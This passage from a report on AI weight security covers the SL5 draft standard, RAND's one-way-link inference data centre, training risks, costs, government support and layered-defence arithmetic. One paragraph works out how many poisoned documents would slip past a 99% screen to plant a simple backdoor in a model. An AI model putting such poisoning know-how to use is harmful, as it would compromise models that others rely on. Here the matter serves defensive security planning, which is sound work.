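*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out draft requirements for those slow parts. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it as members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security are credited as contributors, but this does not mean that either company has endorsed the draft or promised to follow it.

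The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A company could meet this goal by preparing for the switch, even if it never operates at SL5.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It leaves the catalogue's text unchanged and adds notes on how to apply 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's families. The largest groups are communications protection (11 controls) and supply-chain risk (9). A company that already follows the catalogue can quickly see what SL5 would add. Ten of the 43 notes add little new, because they mainly refer the reader to existing NIST guidance on supply chains.

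It is also deliberately incomplete, covering only what takes years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version on the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold secret data. NIST (2026) is writing its own AI overlays, but in its January outline it assumed that users had implemented only the catalogue's moderate baseline, so a company could follow those overlays and still fall far short of SL5.

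Under the draft, the whole SL5 network has no outside connection. It contains smaller **weight enclaves**, the only places where machines can read the protected weights directly. An enclave runs only code that someone has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't write and run new code there on the spot. They can experiment more freely on the rest of the network, where models may also run experiments inside confined machines. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt.

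This arrangement suits a company whose models do much of its AI research, which is the draft's main use case. Such a company may earn more from what a model discovers internally than from selling access to it. But an isolated network can't serve the public, so a company that relied on sales of its best model would have to keep a copy elsewhere. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need this protection could exist before it is ready.

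Buildings come first because some protections are hard to add later. The draft adapts the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through a small space between two interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored. Shielding stops equipment from leaking radio signals that a spy could read. The racks that hold weights need their own shielding, which must weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

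Chips take just as long to prepare. Designers have to add security features before they send a chip's design to the factory, so a company that asks for these features only when it needs SL5 will have to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can stop the host computer from accessing their memory, even when an intruder controls it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for this, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim to protect against physical attack.

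The company also has to find and vet the people who will run the facility. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a long disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance form, and candidates for the top two levels also have interviews. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must always be present. The company must recheck them every 13 months.

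Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is one of the draft's weakest points. An employer can't use all the records and powers that a government investigator can, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. The draft also lets a company's security chief certify the company's own buildings. A government inspector would have less reason to overlook a fault that is expensive to fix. The task force is asking whether self-certification gives any real assurance.

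### RAND's data centre for finished models

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed an SL5 data centre that would be used only for inference, which means running trained models to get answers. The design separates the system into zones, connects them with one-way links, and controls what passes between them with small components that engineers can verify mathematically.

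**Separate zones** limit how far an intruder can get. Someone who takes over the machines that receive questions has not yet reached the machines that hold the weights.

**One-way links**, called data diodes, let information travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so it can't send anything back, whatever software an intruder installs. A firewall, by contrast, usually filters traffic in software, and an intruder may be able to change its rules.

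**Formally verified components** handle the exchange between zones. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component follows its specification. The proof covers every input the specification describes, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them. Such proofs become very difficult for large programs, which is one reason RAND wants each component to have as few features as possible. Under RAND's proposal, engineers would apply the same security goals from the overall plan down to the circuits.

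In a simplified version of such a system, an analyst's question would go through these steps:

1. The question enters through a diode that carries data only inwards.
2. A small verified component rejects anything that isn't a permitted kind of message.
3. The model produces an answer in the zone that holds the weights.
4. Another verified component checks the form and length of the answer.
5. The answer leaves through a separate diode that carries data only outwards.

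An intruder would have to control both the entrance, to send commands, and the exit, to read the replies. An attacker who controlled both could try to hide pieces of the weights in the replies, so the system would also need a tight limit on outgoing data. A proof also doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification or a guard who lets the wrong person in.

These protections make the data centre much less useful for ordinary business, because it has limited connectivity, fixed software and few people with physical access. A model inside could analyse a document that someone sent in, but it would be poorly suited to working as an agent that browses the web or uses a customer's programs. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

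In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and in 2026 it wrote that organisations could build these data centres with proven technologies. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 benchmark covered companies that train models and sell access to them, while the new design gives up training and most outside connections. The design is still a proposal, and RAND's next step would be detailed design and prototypes. Nobody can say how well it would work until someone builds such a data centre and skilled attackers try to get in.

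### Why training is harder to protect

A finished model can run for months on the same software, and its weights don't change. The questions it receives and the answers it sends are tiny compared with the weights. Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires huge amounts of outside data, frequent code changes, and many saved copies of the changing weights. Researchers also need to examine the unfinished model when something goes wrong.

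Incoming data is the hardest part to make safe. An isolated data centre can strictly limit what leaves, which protects against theft, but it can't limit what enters as strictly if it is to train a model. The SL5 draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, and to have people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

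The experiments with poisoned documents show how strict screening would have to be. An attacker who planted 25,000 such documents would get about 250 past a screen that catches 99% of them, enough for the simple backdoor in those tests. Planting 25,000 would be easier to notice than planting 250, but a company still can't rely on a screen just because it catches nearly everything.

A company with chips at several sites might also be unable to use them together to train one model. Chips that train a model together normally exchange data constantly, but each weight enclave must stay in one building, and two enclaves can't have a direct network connection. If a transfer exceeds an enclave's outgoing limit, someone has to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could exchange updates by courier once a day for some kinds of training, but they call the idea speculative.

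This rule may not be necessary. A company could instead connect distant sites through encryption devices from several makers, placed one after another so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Experts disagree about whether such a link could withstand a state. If it could, the company could spread its training over more sites. Otherwise, it would have to put everything in one place. That would add to the concentration of value at training sites, which FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) already describes as unprecedented, and make it easier to disable the company's training with one physical attack.

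RAND's data centre protects a model only once it arrives, so secure inference cannot make up for insecure training. An attacker who copies the model during training doesn't need to break into the data centre where it later runs, and a backdoor planted during training would arrive with the weights.

### What it would cost, and how long it would take

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the most specific public estimate of the cost. In it, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. He proposes a two-to-three-year national programme to develop the necessary tools, beginning with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities for inference. Full-scale construction would follow once these had succeeded.

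Nevo does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centre. Chips, power and cooling are expensive even without special protection, so the extra cost may be much less than tens of billions of dollars. It could still be large compared with the attacker's costs, since RAND puts the budget for a top-priority operation at up to $1 billion. This comparison slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, because a good facility would protect its owner against many operations over many years.

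The pilots could be useful early on. Nevo suggests using them for sensitive government work and as emergency shelters for models that prove more dangerous than expected after training. Such a shelter would be valuable for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, whose abilities the company found hard to judge, though someone might have copied the model before the company moved it.

Slower research could hurt a company more than the cost of construction. Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow a company's progress, but if it did so by 20%, a rival four months behind that kept its full speed would catch up in 20 months. At 5%, it would take 80 months. The risk of losing a lead explains why both Nevo and the task force want companies to prepare for SL5 without necessarily using it at once. Preparation costs money but hardly slows researchers, and a company can put off the slower way of working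 until it has a model that justifies it.

Waiting is risky, however. A company might recognise the danger late, and the task force's six months for switching over is longer than the four-month lead. A state that broke in during that time could steal the model that prompted the decision to switch. Six months is also a goal that no company has tried to meet.

### Help that only governments can give

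A company can't buy an intelligence agency's knowledge of a foreign service's plans the way it buys guards, shielding and software. Nevo wants US agencies to collect information specifically about threats to AI systems and send companies regular and emergency warnings. Some employees would need security clearances to receive them. For example, a company warned that a foreign service is recruiting data-centre technicians could look closely at its own technicians before anything goes wrong.

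Governments also have attack teams that no private firm can match. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical intrusion, social engineering and an insider's credentials. The companies would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. But an agency may be reluctant to use its best zero-days, because it can't use them there again once the company fixes the flaws. The exercises might therefore be easier to withstand than a real attack by an equally skilled service.

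Some equipment is hard to get without the government's help. Only the government and its contractors can get the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified data, and a government programme for trusted chip-making has similar restrictions. Nevo also wants agencies to share more of their technology for making hardware tamper-resistant, though he recognises that they have had reasons to keep it secret. He cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent for giving employers more legal room to vet staff.

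Supply chains need attention from someone with a view of the whole industry, since each company mainly knows its own suppliers. Nevo and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, both recommend that the Commerce Department map where AI hardware comes from. IAPS also recommends that the department discourage data centres from buying components made in China.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would help most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Common specifications for the most demanding kind of attack testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

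Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests to AI companies and governments. The paper discloses that they could benefit from some of its recommendations, and independent reviewers checked it with that in mind. Their interest is a reason for caution about the rankings, but the case for realistic attack tests doesn't depend on the rankings, because without such tests everyone has to rely on experts who disagree.

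### Can any defence hold?

RAND's experts ranged from those who thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 wastes money and time if the first group is right, and if the second is right, even SL5 would fail against such an operation.

A calculation can show where they might differ. RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has the same chance p of getting through each of n independent layers, the chance of getting through all of them is:

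p^n

| Chance of passing each layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

If even the best attackers usually fail at each layer, two layers are plenty, but if they almost always succeed, eight will probably fail too. The extra layers are worth most when the attackers' success rate is between these extremes.

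These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If an attacker has a 5% chance of defeating every layer at once, for example by recruiting a senior administrator, adding more layers can't reduce the attacker's overall chance of success below 5%.

Stuxnet got into Natanz despite Iran's serious efforts to protect the site, but its makers didn't have to take terabytes of data out. An isolated network with a strict limit on outgoing data could therefore stop a theft but still be open to sabotage. Some of RAND's experts thought such a limit would be incredibly useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and harmful.

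Realistic tests would narrow the dispute but not settle it quickly. If a team makes n separate attempts and fails every time, the highest success rate that is still consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If attackers fail in every quarterly exercise for a year, their true success rate could still be as high as 53%. After two years, it could still be as high as 31%. To bring that figure down to 5%, the defenders would have to win 59 times in a row, which would take almost 15 years, and the company would keep changing its systems during that time. Tests are better at finding specific weaknesses than at proving that a system is safe.

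Brundage would aim to make stealing the weights of the most capable models cost much more than recreating them, which is a more modest goal than stopping every attack. If a state spends $1 billion per attempt and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, it will spend $10 billion on average for each successful theft. At that price, it may prefer to train its own model. The comparison is less reassuring if the state can't get enough chips for training, because theft may then be its only quick way to get a frontier model.

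He also argues that no company needs to bear the full cost. Governments and philanthropists could pay for research into confidential computing and for open, well-documented designs that let staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. Each company would still have to fit the designs to its own systems, but it wouldn't have to start from nothing. He points out that better security is sometimes more convenient too, as when staff began using a single login for all their programs. He says nobody knows how cheap weight security could become, because so few people have tried to make it cheap.

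Brundage is optimistic partly because he would let the company choose how much convenience to sacrifice for each model, and would leave most algorithmic insights without such strict protection. The SL5 draft is more ambitious because the assets it aims to protect include research and software that would help a rival build similar models.

### Planning for a theft

If even eight layers may fail, companies and governments also need to decide what they will do when someone steals a model. RAND left this out of its 2024 study but called it important. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked shared plans for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness.

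Under the usual response plan, a company that detects an intruder cuts off their access, preserves the evidence and warns the government, which can then warn likely targets. None of these steps recovers stolen weights, and the plan fails completely if the company doesn't notice an intruder as patient as the Brickstorm group.

Measures that don't depend on detecting a theft are therefore especially valuable. A developer can leave dangerous biological information out of a model's training, so that a thief who removes the model's refusals still doesn't get the knowledge. The thief could try to add it, but would need the right data and expertise. Giving defenders early access to a new model also helps. Developers can keep discoveries such as code-breaking methods on a separate system, so that someone who steals only the weights doesn't get them. These precautions would help even without a theft,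 because a rival may soon build a similar model itself.

Such planning is dangerous if a company treats it as a substitute for prevention. Prevention still matters because even a defence that can't stop the strongest states reduces the number of thieves. A state that steals a frontier model has reason to keep it from criminals and terrorists, who could use it against that state too, but each additional thief makes a wider leak more likely. A company at SL4 might still lose its weights to a top-priority operation, but could probably keep them from most other governments and gangs that wanted a copy.
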